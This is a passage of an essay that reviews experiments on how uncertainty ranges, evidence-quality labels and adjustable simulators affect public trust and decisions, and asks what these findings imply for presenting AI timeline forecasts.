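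### Trust in uncertain numbers

Forecasters sometimes avoid ranges because they fear losing readers' trust. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues tested this in five experiments with 5,780 participants, including one with 1,700 readers of the BBC News website (*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, 2020). Participants read a statistic on a subject such as unemployment or migration. Some versions gave only the number, others added a numerical range, and others added only a note that the true figure could be higher or lower.

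Participants noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the number and its source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words. This is encouraging for forecasters who want to publish a range. However, the ranges were fairly narrow and described present or past facts, such as the number of unemployed people. Lifland's 80% range for the automated coder runs from mid-2027 to 2085, and readers may react differently to a range that wide.

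Later experiments were less encouraging. In *The effects of communicating scientific uncertainty on trust and decision making in a public health context* (2022), Schneider, Freeman and colleagues told 6,489 participants in three studies about a health measure, and told some of them that the evidence for it was of high, low or uncertain quality. Compared with no label, a label of low or uncertain quality reduced trust and made participants less willing to use the information, while a label of high quality made no significant difference. Explaining the reason for the rating did not change these effects. A forecaster of superintelligence who labelled the evidence honestly would have to call it weak, and would probably lose some trust. That loss would be justified if readers would otherwise trust the forecast too much.

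False confidence can lead to a greater loss of trust later. Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022), in *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, showed 328 British adults an announcement about a COVID-19 vaccine that sounded either certain or uncertain. Participants then learned that the vaccine was less effective than the announcement suggested. Support for vaccination fell more among those who read the certain version. AI forecasters often change their dates, sometimes by years, so a single confident date is likely to disappoint readers in the same way.

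Better decisions matter more than trust, and a study of weather forecasts measured both. In *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error*, Joslyn and LeClerc (2012) asked students to decide when to treat roads against ice. Those who saw the probability of freezing made better decisions than those who saw only a predicted temperature, and trusted the forecast more. Probabilities might not help readers of AI forecasts as much. Meteorologists can check thousands of past probabilities against the weather, but nobody can check whether events with a 26% probability in the AI Futures Model happen 26% of the time.

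Ranges also leave room for wishful thinking. In *Seeing What You Want to See* (2017), Dieckmann, Gregory and colleagues found that people given only the two ends of a range tended to assume the true value lay in the part that suited their existing views. The effect was weaker when people also learned which values within the range were most likely. This is a reason to present an AI forecast as a full probability curve rather than a range such as "between 2027 and 2085".

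### Trust in adjustable models

Simulators can help because people are poor at predicting how a system will behave. In *Understanding public complacency about climate change* (2007), John Sterman and Linda Booth Sweeney found that most of the MIT graduate students they tested wrongly thought the concentration of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere could level off while emissions still exceeded removals. A simulator corrects this mistake at once by showing the concentration continuing to rise.

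In *Combining role-play with interactive simulation to motivate informed climate action* (2018), Rooney-Varga, Sterman and colleagues studied one of the most widely used simulators. More than 2,000 people in eight countries acted as delegates to climate negotiations, entered their pledges into a model and saw the resulting temperature. Surveys before and after the 39 sessions showed gains in knowledge, a greater sense of urgency and a stronger intention to act. The increase in intention to act was associated with greater urgency but not with gains in knowledge.

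The study compared the same people before and after a session, so it cannot separate the effect of the simulator from that of the role-play and discussion. The participants also changed pledges rather than the model's scientific assumptions. Users of an AI timelines model have a harder job because they have to choose the assumptions themselves, with no established science to base the values on.

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018) tested whether people are more willing to use a model when they can adjust its predictions. Participants could earn money by predicting students' test scores, either on their own or with a statistical model. About a third chose the model when they had to accept its predictions unchanged, compared with about three-quarters when they could make small changes. In another experiment, participants were about as likely to choose the model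 whether they could change its predictions by 2, 5 or 10 points.

A little control over a model was therefore enough to make people accept it. This helped in that experiment because the model predicted better than the participants did, but it could be harmful with a model of superintelligence, whose accuracy nobody has established. Users who have moved five sliders may trust the resulting date more, even if the sliders do not affect the equations that matter most.

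None of these experiments used AI forecasts, and there seems to be no published study that compares ways of presenting them. A useful study would randomly assign readers to see a single date, a probability curve with reasons, or an adjustable model. It would then test whether they could name the assumptions behind the date and whether they changed their minds by a sensible amount when given new evidence. Researchers should also ask readers in the adjustable-model group for their own date beforehand, to find out how many move the sliders until the model produces that date.
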